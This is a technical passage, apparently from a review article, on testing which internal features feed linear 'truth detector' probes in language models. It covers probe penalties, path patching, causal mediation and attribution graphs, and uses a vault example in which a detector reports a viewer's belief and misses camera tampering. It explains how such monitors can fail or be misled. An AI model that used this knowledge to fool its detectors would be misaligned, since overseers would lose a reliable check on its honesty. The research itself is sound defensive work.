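where *λ* is the strength of the penalty and *n* is the number of examples. Consider a loud direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with the target, and a quiet one where both numbers are 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.8 and 1, so the quiet direction comes first. With *λ*/*n* = 0.1, they are about 0.73 and 0.01. A finite sample gives almost every direction some small covariance with the target by chance, so an unpenalized probe can end up dominated by quiet directions that mean nothing.

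Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with probes for the year in which a named person was born. They replaced the part of the activation along the probe's direction with the value from a prompt about someone else, then checked whether the model's predicted decade moved toward the other person's. With the unpenalized probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. With the best penalty it was 7.1, and with a direction they optimized for this test it was 6.4. Yet the unpenalized probe was the most accurate of the three at predicting birth years on the data used to fit it.

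In these experiments, strengthening the penalty improved the effect of the replacement up to a point and then made it worse. A penalty also doesn't solve the noise-cancelling problem, since two of Haufe and colleagues' three logistic classifiers had one and still put large weights on channels with no signal.

Tiwari and colleagues concluded that "the features the probe relies on" is not well defined for logistic regression unless someone fixes the penalty arbitrarily, and they left that probe out of their main analysis. They are right about the fitting method, but a finished detector has one definite set of weights, and ablating a feature where the probe reads it changes the raw score by exactly *f*(*w*·*d*). An investigator can therefore name the sources of a particular fitted detector, but should not assume that they are the sources of "a logistic probe for truth" in general. If the developer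 refits the probe with another penalty, the list of sources may no longer apply, even if the accuracy hasn't changed, so it would make sense to treat probes with different penalties as separate candidates.

### Whether the model uses what the detector reads

The discussion so far has covered which features feed the detector. Tiwari and colleagues mainly studied a separate question, whether the model's own answers depend on those same features.

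Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements to call true or false, under a prompt telling it to answer incorrectly. Their main probe, designed by Bürger and colleagues, separates a statement's truth from whether it contains a negation, and has no penalty to choose. It ranked a true statement above a false one 98 percent of the time. They then ranked the 16,384 features of a dictionary at layer 20, once by the size of *w*·*d* and once by how much a small change in the feature shifted the model's preference for "True" over "False."

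The probe's top 100 features and the model's top 100 had only 12 in common, and the overlap stayed between 11 and 14 percent for lists of 16 to 200 features. By chance, two lists of 100 would share less than one feature on average.

Next, the team ablated features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were high on both lists flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing equally large sets that were high only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and removing random sets flipped 1 percent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller (12.2 against 8.5 percent) when the team chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half.

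Removing these features changed the model's answers from "True" to "False" on 86 of 800 statements and from "False" to "True" on only 4. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent, so the changes did not make the model more honest. The features apparently supplied evidence for "True", whether or not "True" was correct.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried choosing features by both activation and weight. They trained a filter to reproduce the probe's score from as few terms *f*(*w*·*d*) as possible, then ablated the top 16 features it kept. Only 3 of these were among the 16 features with the largest weights.

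| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation and weight together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Largest weights | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Model's answer most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features in the top row changed the probe's score the most, so they are the best available list of what the detector reads. They also flipped the most answers, nearly as many as removing the probe's whole direction from the stream (18.1 percent). This makes the contrast in the paper's title look less sharp, because many of the features with the largest weights, which mostly did not drive the model's answers, also contributed little to the probe's score. These results come from one model, one layer and one dictionary, so other detectors may behave differently.

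Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe a simple case in which a model holds two copies of the same number and its output depends only on the second. A probe on the first copy predicts the output perfectly, but changing that copy has no effect on the output. They then ablated single features in four language models and compared the change in the model's answer with two predictions. Estimates from the model's local sensitivity got the direction of the change right in 91 to 97 percent of cases, while estimates from a linear probe got it right in 17 to 35 percent. The probe's score was low partly because many of the features were active only at tokens it didn't read, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong.

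Probes with similar accuracy can also differ in how much their directions affect the model. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, added probe directions to the activations for false statements to make LLaMA-2-13B call them true. On a scale where 1 means the model accepts the false statements as confidently as true ones, the direction from a logistic probe trained on statements about cities scored 0.13, and the difference between the average activations for true and false statements scored 0.77. The two kinds of probe had very similar accuracy on the test statements.

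The first question matters more for choosing between detectors. A detector is most useful when the model's answer doesn't reflect what the model represents, as with the small model that answered yes to everything while a probe could usually tell true from false. A truth detector may therefore be working as intended even if it reads features that don't affect the answer. The second question helps the investigator decide what to call those features. In the SmartVault, the predictor needs the diamond's location to work out the footage, so there is less reason to label a feature "world state" if it only correlates with the location and affects nothing downstream.

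## Testing the routes into a detector by intervention

A list of what a detector reads describes its score on ordinary inputs, where the truth and the viewer's belief change together. To learn how the score would change if only one of them changed, an investigator has to alter that one inside the model and hold the other fixed. An established theory covers such experiments, because medical and social researchers often want to know how much of a cause's influence passes through a particular intermediate step.

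### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Let *X* be the treatment, *Z* the amount of aspirin and *Y* the patient's recovery. Write *x*₀ for no drug, *x*₁ for the drug, and *Z*(*x*) for the aspirin the patient would take under treatment *x*. Then:

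total effect = *Y*(*x*₁, *Z*(*x*₁)) − *Y*(*x*₀, *Z*(*x*₀))

natural direct effect = *Y*(*x*₁, *Z*(*x*₀)) − *Y*(*x*₀, *Z*(*x*₀))

natural indirect effect = *Y*(*x*₀, *Z*(*x*₁)) − *Y*(*x*₀, *Z*(*x*₀))

The direct effect is the benefit of the drug when patients take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is the change in their health when they don't get the drug but take as much aspirin as it would have led them to take. A clinical trial can't measure either effect for a single patient, who either gets the drug or doesn't. Researchers can easily measure both for a single prompt in a language model, because they can rerun the model on that prompt with any internal value replaced.

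The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but they may not in other systems. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The total effect is recovery, but the direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too.

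Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to language models, with a component of the model in place of the aspirin. In their example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1 percent of the time and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1, which gives the total effect. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it would have had with "man". To test attention heads, they used other sentences and swapped "she" for "he". On these sentences, changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, had as much effect as changing all of them.

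Pearl also defines the effect of a single route. Suppose *X* affects *Y* along the route *X* → *M* → *N* → *Y*, but *X* also affects *N* directly and *M* also affects *Y* directly. Holding *M* or *N* fixed would block the route of interest. Pearl's solution is to give different versions of the same variable to different recipients. *N* gets the new value of *M* and the old value of *X*, while *Y* gets the new value of *N* and the old value of *M*:

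path-specific effect = *Y*(*M*(*x*₀), *N*(*x*₀, *M*(*x*₁))) − *Y*(*M*(*x*₀), *N*(*x*₀, *M*(*x*₀)))

### Path patching with the score as the target

Path patching does this inside a neural network. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to explain how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone, where the right next word is "Mary". They started from the model's output and worked backward. With a detector's score as the starting point instead, the procedure is:

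1. Choose an original prompt and a counterfactual one. Run the model on both and save every component's output.
2. Choose a sender, such as one attention head. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the counterfactual run. Hold every other head at its saved original output, and recompute the MLPs (components that process each token separately).
3. Read the detector's score. Its change from the original is the sender's direct effect, meaning the part that passes through no other head.
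4. To test a longer route, from the sender through a receiver to the detector, record the input that the receiver would get in step 2. Then run the original prompt once more with that input given to the receiver and everything after it recomputed. The change in the score is the effect of the longer route.
5. Repeat for every possible sender. Treat the ones with large effects as the next receivers, and continue upstream.

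For a linear probe on the raw residual stream, step 3 adds little to the list of contributions the investigator already has. If the MLPs are also held fixed, the direct effect is *w*·(*c*ₙₑw − *c*ₒₗd), the change in one term of the sum. The new information comes from step 4, which connects those terms to upstream computations.

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in seven groups. Some detect that a name has appeared twice, others steer attention away from it, and the Name Movers copy the remaining name to the output. This suggested that repeating the correct name in an extra sentence could make the model prefer the wrong one. The model did so 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent for ordinary sentences and 0.4 percent when the extra sentence repeated the wrong name. Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

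Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. The investigator claims that only certain routes matter, feeds the counterfactual prompt into all the others, and measures how much the output changes. To send different inputs along different routes, they copy each shared component once for every route that uses it. The result is

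proportion explained = 1 − (average change from patching the "unimportant" routes) ÷ (average change from patching all routes)

One such test examined induction heads, which help a model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. The usual simple account of these heads explained only 28.2 percent of their effect in a two-layer model. Adding omitted routes raised this to 73.5 percent. An investigator who has found one plausible route into a detector should therefore check how much of the detector's score that route explains before relying on it.

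A large effect from intervening on a component shows that the signal passes through it, but the component may only relay the signal. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes this point about model capabilities, and proposes patching weights instead of activations to find where a model implements them. For a detector, the investigator has to trace the route back to a reference computation for belief or world state.

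### Direct and indirect effects in the vault

In the four-variable model, a scene with a diamond and no tampering has *W* = *B* = 1. If an investigator sets *W* to 0 and lets everything downstream recompute, the camera shows an empty pedestal and *B* becomes 0. The detector reading *W* and the detector reading *B* both drop from 1 to 0, so this patch can't distinguish them.

Holding *B* at 1 does separate them. The output of the detector reading *W* still drops by 1, while the output of the one reading *B* doesn't change. The table adds two mixtures and a nonlinear detector. All five detectors have a threshold of 0.5 and agree on every untampered scene.

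| Detector's score | Drop when *W* switches off (total) | Drop when *W* switches off and *B* is held at 1 (direct) | Drop when only *B* switches off (indirect) | Score when *W* = 0 and *B* = 1 | Output in a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | absent (right) |
| *B* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | present (wrong) |
| 0.7*W* + 0.3*B* | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | absent (right) |
| 0.3*W* + 0.7*B* | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | present (wrong) |
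| max(*W*, *B*) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | present (wrong) |

The direct effect predicts the errors because *W* = 0 with *B* = 1 is the tampering case missing from the data, in which the diamond is gone but the viewer believes it is there. Each detector's score in that case is 1 minus its direct drop, so a detector with a direct drop below 0.5 will miss the theft. The investigator can work this out without seeing any tampered scenes, labeled or not.

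The last detector outputs "present" if the diamond is there or if the viewer believes it is. This is the looser rule on which the proposal to prefer reporters that read early failed. Switching off *W* alone or *B* alone gives the same results for this detector as for the direct translator. Its direct and indirect effects don't add up to its total effect, so subtracting the indirect effect from the total would wrongly give a direct drop of 1.

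Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that this is a general limitation of patching one place at a time. They consider every formula for the output that uses products of up to three activations, in an idealized network with linear connections. Single patches leave 30.0 percent of the dimensions of this set undetermined with two patched places, and 71.4 percent with five. In 185 runs on three real models, single patches did give some evidence about every formula of this kind. But in 171 of those runs, patching two places together made the interaction predicted from their connection over ten times as visible, in mean square, as single patches did.

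An interaction that single patches can't measure may still be small. Kadu and colleagues tested one connection in the circuit for Mary and John by altering an upstream head and measuring how much a Name Mover's effect changed. The median change across runs was 2.62 percent of the effect's typical size.

The vault calculation also depends on which variable is held fixed. Suppose a detector reads *O*, what the camera shows. It misses every theft, as the detector reading *B* does. But *W* affects its score through *O* without passing through *B*, so the score still drops by 1 when *B* is held at 1, and the detector looks like a direct translator. "Direct" only means that the effect bypasses the variable the investigator chose to hold fixed. Here the investigator should hold *O* fixed, which also fixes *B*.

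The intervention also differs from a real theft because it leaves *T* at 0. For example, a detector with the score *B* − *T* discounts the viewer's belief whenever someone has tampered with the camera. In a theft, its score is 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct. Under the intervention, *W* = 0, *B* = 1 and *T* = 0, so its score is 1 and the test wrongly predicts that the detector would miss a theft. An investigator who has found the tampering computation can correct the prediction by also setting *T* to 1.

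The test separates the detectors by putting the model in a state that never occurs in the ambiguous data. This is also its main risk, because a real network may respond to an unfamiliar state in ways it never would on actual inputs.

### Choices that affect the result

A patch can reveal only the routes that carry a difference between the original prompt and the counterfactual prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, observes that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments change either the symbol that labels the correct option or that option's content, because the two changes test different things.

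Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", which it completes with a number 88.1 percent of the time. When they added random noise to the input of one head, the rate fell to 82.5 percent. When they instead replaced the head's output with its output from a prompt containing a different number, the rate was 88.0 percent. They suggest that the head helps the model recognize that a number is present, whatever its value.

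For the vault, the natural counterfactual is the same scene with an empty pedestal. An unrelated scene would also change whether there is a vault or a camera, so the patch would mix all of these differences. However, a closely matched pair can't show the effect of anything the two prompts share. For example, *T* is 0 in both of two untampered scenes, so patching between them can't reveal a route from the tampering computation to a detector. To test for that route, the investigator needs other text in which *T* varies.

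**Corrupting or restoring.** Researchers can copy a counterfactual activation into the original run, which corrupts it, or copy an original activation into the counterfactual run, which restores part of it. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which produce a score much as detectors do. Its documentation recommends corrupting to find which components are necessary and restoring to find which are sufficient.

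Suppose a detector's score is 1 if either of two heads is active, and both are active when there is a diamond. Corrupting one head has no effect because the other is still active. Restoring one head in a run without a diamond raises the score from 0 to 1. If the score is instead 1 only when both heads are active, corrupting one head lowers it from 1 to 0, and restoring one head has no effect.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two results differ by an interaction term:

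effect of corrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

In the "either head" example this is 0 = 1 + (−1), and in the "both heads" example it is 1 = 0 + 1. The interaction is small when the two prompts are close or when the rest of the network is nearly linear between them. On a grammar task where the prompts differed by one word, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by corrupting and by restoring gave almost the same order (correlation 0.996). The correlation was 0.509 when the Mary and John sentences were paired with sentences containing three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium it was 0.15 on that task, and in GPT-2 XL it was 0.10 on a number-comparison task.

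In the vault, restoring can produce *W* = 0 with *B* = 1 in a single patch, by switching on *B* alone in an empty scene. The last detector in the table then rises from 0 to 1, while the direct translator stays at 0. An investigator should run the test in both directions, since a large disagreement between the results would suggest that the patch missed some copy of the belief or the world state.

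An investigator should measure the detector's raw score, because its output label may not change when an intervention has only a partial effect. For example, switching off *B* lowers the score of 0.7*W* + 0.3*B* from 1 to 0.7, but the label is still "present". Dividing each change by the detector's total effect makes detectors with different scales comparable, although the ratio becomes unstable when the total effect is small.

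Averaging can also hide a patch's effects. If a patch raises the score by 0.4 on half the scenes and lowers it by 0.4 on the rest, the average change is zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measures in which opposite changes don't cancel. They also describe a case where cancellation is useful. A researcher studying how a model compares animal sizes could ask it "which is bigger" and "which is smaller" equally often, so that the model's general bias toward common words averages out.

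**Single components or groups.** Patching heads one at a time takes little compute and shows which heads to examine further, but it misses effects that depend on several heads together. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 10,296 patches, and the number of possible groups grows rapidly with group size. Missing these combined effects hardly mattered in Vig and colleagues' experiments, because the sum of the single-head effects differed from the effect of changing all heads together by at most 11.3 percent. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the small interactions to the fact that the prompts differed by only a pronoun.

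On the Mary and John task, by contrast, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads reduced the model's preference for the right name less than ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit. When choosing between detectors, the sensible groups to test are those suggested by the earlier search for references, such as every head that carries the viewer's belief.

### Gradient approximations and automated search

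Exact path patching needs at least one run for every combination of sender and prompt pair. With 144 heads and 200 pairs, the direct routes alone take 28,800 runs. Attribution patching needs only a few passes per pair to cover all the senders. It uses the slope estimate that Marks and colleagues applied to the biographies, but multiplies the slope by the change from the original activation to the counterfactual one, rather than to zero.

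The estimate can be very inaccurate where the effect levels off. Suppose an activation reaches the detector through the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. At an input of 6, the curve's value is 0.9975 and its slope is about 0.0025. The estimated effect of moving the input to 0 is therefore −0.015, while the real effect is −0.50. Averaging the slope over several points, as Marks and colleagues did, reduces this error but requires more passes.

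These approximations do well in benchmarks. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) compared automated methods on four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and methods that train a mask to select which components to keep were the best at locating circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the same benchmark, in which combining several methods helped, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. The competition scored each method by how well its circuits reproduced the model's behavior across a range of circuit sizes.

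A good score on these benchmarks is only indirect evidence that a method will find a detector's sources. The benchmarks test how well a circuit reproduces the model's answers, but a detector may read signals that don't affect those answers. Some benchmarks also use small networks compiled from known code. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interactions in 99 of 129 such networks, so these networks are easier to analyze than trained models.

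Automated searches can also discard components that matter. *APP* (2025), which proposes a faster form of path patching, warns that automatically discovered circuits can be noisy and may omit components that count against the model's answer. Such an omission would be a serious problem for a truth detector that subtracts belief. If its score is (*W* + *B*) − *B*, removing the negative term leaves *W* + *B*, and a good detector would appear to depend on belief.

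Gradients therefore seem best for shortening the list of candidate routes, and exact patching for testing the ones that affect the choice. The shortlist should include components with negative effects and any component that the earlier search linked to belief, even if its estimated effect is near zero, since a small gradient may only mean that the effect has leveled off.

### Compensation and redundant routes

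Removing a component can have little effect because other components take over. Wang and colleagues removed all three main Name Mover heads at once and expected the model to fail, but the gap between its internal scores for the right and wrong names fell by only 5 percent. Other heads, most of which had contributed little before, had started copying the name. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which rewards having a backup.

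A detector's score could likewise change little when its belief input is removed, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the detector doesn't depend on belief. Only components between the removed part and the detector's layer can compensate in this way. Path patching holds other heads at their original values so that they can't compensate, although the MLPs can still respond. Its result describes the route the signal normally takes, and actually removing the component may have a different effect.

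Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the backup heads as a case of negative interaction, which makes these heads look unimportant when researchers corrupt them one at a time. Ranking heads by restoring them instead misses the heads that detect repeated names. These score near zero because they matter only when other heads are active too.

Redundant components can distort a test even when none of them compensates for another's removal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a network that decides by majority vote among identical components. Any majority of them is enough to reproduce the decision, so an explanation that leaves out the rest will pass a test of sufficiency. Wang and colleagues checked for such omissions by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, then comparing the two. With nothing removed, the circuit reproduced 87 percent of the model's performance.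 But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, some opened a gap between the circuit and the model of up to 87 percent of the model's original performance.

In the vault test, missing a copy of the viewer's belief makes a human simulator look more like a direct translator than it is. Suppose the model stores the belief in two places and the simulator reads the average of the two. If the investigator holds only one copy at 1 while switching *W* off, the other copy drops to 0 and the score falls by 0.5, as if half of the simulator's signal came straight from the world state. Missing a copy of *W* makes a direct translator look worse than it is.

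### Patches that create unnatural states

Even a successful patch may work by a mechanism that the model never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their normal range. Suppose the activations for one kind of input all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin, even though each coordinate is normal by itself. This shift is harmless if later layers don't respond to it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs.

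Patches along a chosen direction are especially prone to this. Suppose one activation carries *W* but doesn't affect the detector, while a second affects the detector but is always 0 in normal runs, so neither transmits *W* to the score. If an investigator patches a scene with activations (0, 0) along the diagonal direction (1, 1), using a scene with activations (1, 0), the activations become (0.5, 0.5). The second activation is no longer 0, so the score changes, and the investigator would see a route from *W* to the detector that doesn't exist in the unpatched model. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice.

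In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal behavior. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which interventions had depended on them. They also trained a search for directions that would change the model's answer in the intended way. When the planted pathways drove neurons outside their usual ranges, 81 to 100 percent of the search's successes on a task about gendered pronouns came mainly through those pathways.

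Measuring how far the patched activation is from normal ones failed as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway. These successes were often closer to normal activations than genuine successes were.

In a better test, Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into the ranges they have in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove neurons outside those ranges. When each neuron stayed in its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version of the test helped in only some of these cases.

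The vault test is likely to produce this harder case. *W* = 0 and *B* = 1 are each normal values, but they never occur together in the ambiguous data. A check on individual neurons could therefore pass even if the model's response to the combination is an artifact.

The evidence from unmodified models is more encouraging, because at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. But the same check caught no more than 2.6 percent of the planted cases in which only the combination of neuron values was unusual, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases are. Direction searches also looked riskier in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen kept the search away from the main directions that carry the real signal, about 30 percent of its successes on a grammar task relied on out-of-range neurons.

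Before holding a direction from such a search fixed, an investigator should remove it from ordinary runs, as Steele and colleagues did with their belief directions, to check whether the model normally uses it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts, and control patches of unrelated states. In the vault, one control is to replace the world-state activation with one from a different scene that also contains a diamond, which should leave the score almost unchanged. Another is to hold an unrelated computation fixed instead of *B*. Switching *W* off should then lower both detectors' scores by their full amounts. If the investigator has unlabelled scenes in which the detectors disagree, they can also compare the activations in those scenes with the ones the patch produces. If the activations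 are very different, the patch is a poor stand-in for real tampering.

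## Tracing a detector's score in an attribution graph

An attribution graph helps investigators find routes they don't already suspect, which they can then test by patching. It maps how a model's features contribute to each other and to one chosen score on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to explain how an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku produced their next word. The same method works with a detector's score as the end point.

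### Building the graph

MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing because they are nonlinear and many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a wide, sparse network that predicts an MLP's output from its input. Its features replace the MLP's computation, unlike those of a sparse autoencoder, which describe what an activation contains. Each transcoder feature has an input direction, which determines when it is active, and an output direction, which it adds to the residual stream.

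Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. To build a graph for one prompt, they did the following:

1. Run the model and save its attention patterns (how much each head takes from each earlier token) and its normalization divisors. Hold both at these values from then on.
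2. Replace every MLP with transcoder features. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output exactly, add the difference back as an error node.
3. Start from the score to be explained and calculate how much each upstream node contributes to it. Repeat for the features that contribute most, and continue upstream to the words of the prompt.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the score.

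The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

edge = *f*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *f*ₛ is the source's activation and *w*ₛₜ measures how well its output direction matches the target's input direction, including any route through the attention heads. If one source has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.5, the edges are 2 and −0.5, and the target's total input is 1.5. The edges always add up in this way because steps 1 and 2 leave nothing nonlinear between one feature and the next.

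In one example, the research model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the three words that supply those letters. For instance, features for "Digital" feed features that promote a word starting with D, and those feed features that promote "DAG". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for one word, the features for its initial weakened too.

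Pruning relies on a measure of influence. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

They then keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges, but it can discard many weak edges that matter in combination.

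Cross-layer features make graphs shorter, but they can hide steps. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, an interaction absent from the cross-layer graph. A source that seems to feed a detector directly may therefore act through several steps in the real model.

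### How much of the model a graph accounts for

Error nodes have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could not trace the features behind Haiku's refusal back to the request.

Two scores measure how common these dead ends are. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's words rather than to an error node. The completeness score is the share of each node's immediate inputs that does not come from errors, averaged over all nodes, with more weight given to influential ones.

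Suppose a detector gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from a word and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.8), or about 0.67. The replacement score is more informative for tracing where the detector's score comes from, because a path missing even one step doesn't reach its source.

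Later work reports higher scores on other models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a library for training cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the total number of active features but lets the number in each layer vary.

| Source | Model and transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues (one sample prompt) | 18-layer model, one transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |
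| Ameisen and colleagues (same prompt) | 18-layer model, cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, cross-layer | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, cross-layer | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |

The models and prompts differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. A replacement score of 0.62 means 38 percent of the influence starts at error nodes. Anyone tracing a detector would need to recalculate the scores with the detector as the end point, because these graphs end at output words.

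The gaps may be largest in the layers where some detectors take their input. Zhuo and colleagues' best transcoder left 27 percent of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, averaged over 36 layers. In layers 15 to 19, a version with the same number of active features at every layer left more than 40 percent unexplained, and letting the number vary by layer reduced this by less than two percentage points.

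Even a graph with few errors may describe a different mechanism from the model's own, because the transcoder only has to produce the right output. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by ablating features in the original model and measuring the effects on other features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences between features in the graph. Larger perturbations had fairly similar effects in the model and its replacement one layer later, but the effects diverged rapidly over further layers. Patching tests are therefore more important for long paths in a graph than for short ones.

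In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) raise another problem with the features. Across 13 open transcoders, they found that many features closely matched a single MLP neuron. In late layers, these neuron features typically accounted for around half of all feature activations. The other features varied more between training runs and did not match how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. In one comparison of dictionaries with 32,000 features, only about 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and about 7,600 of those were neuron features.

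Two investigators who trace the same detector with different transcoders could get different lists of sources. If a choice between detectors depends on a feature that appears in only one transcoder training run, the investigator should look for other evidence.

### Making the probe's score the end point

An attribution graph for an output word can miss what feeds a detector's score. For example, a model might be given a harassment report that quotes a toxic remark and output the harmless word "removed" next. The graph for "removed" may not show how the model recognized the remark as toxic. Concept-Targeted Attribution, the method in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, instead builds the graph for a linear probe's score.

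The researchers applied the method to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and whether a question needs several steps of reasoning. Each probe's direction was the difference between the average activations of two classes, with 5,000 examples per class. The truthfulness data mixed statements about cities, counterfactual statements and Spanish–English translations. For the ablations, they traced each probe at the layer where its average score on positive examples rose most steeply, within limits on accuracy.

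Each prompt had two attribution graphs, one for the probe's score and one for the model's next token. Each ablation targeted the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. The table gives the probe's average score after each ablation and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the model's top next token changed.

| Features removed | Gemma: toxicity | Gemma: truthfulness | Llama: toxicity | Llama: truthfulness |
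|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 41.9 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 (0%) | 29.8 (25%) | −0.10 (0%) | 0.11 (0%) |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 (100%) | 41.8 (100%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.09 (100%) |
| In both graphs | 36.5 (38%) | 2.9 (67%) | 0.67 (78%) | 0.08 (17%) |

In Gemma, removing about 190 probe-only features cut the toxicity probe's score by 60 percent without changing any output token, while removing about 347 token-only features changed every output token and barely affected the score. The second removal is a partial control, since it shows that removing many features doesn't automatically lower the score. But any token-only features after the probe's layer couldn't have affected the score, so removing random features from earlier layers would have been a stricter control.

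Truthfulness in Gemma is much less separate from the output, because most of what drives this probe also helps determine what the model writes next. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by 12.0, or 29 percent, and changed the output token on a quarter of the prompts. Removing the shared features lowered it by 38.9, or 93 percent, and changed the token on two-thirds of them. The two sets were similar in size, at about 168 and 190 features, so size doesn't explain the difference.

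In Llama, removing the roughly 11 probe-only features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score, lowering it by 0.001, compared with 0.02 for the token-only features. However, the probe barely detected truthfulness at the layer the team traced, where it was only 55.2 percent accurate, compared with 88.2 percent in Gemma. The Llama result therefore doesn't show whether a good truthfulness probe in that model would have separate sources.

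A detector that shares features with the model's output isn't necessarily flawed, because a model that uses the truth to decide what to write could have the same features driving both its output and the detector's score. A comparison of detectors has to include these shared features, since an investigator who examined just the probe-only features would miss most of what drives Gemma's truthfulness score.

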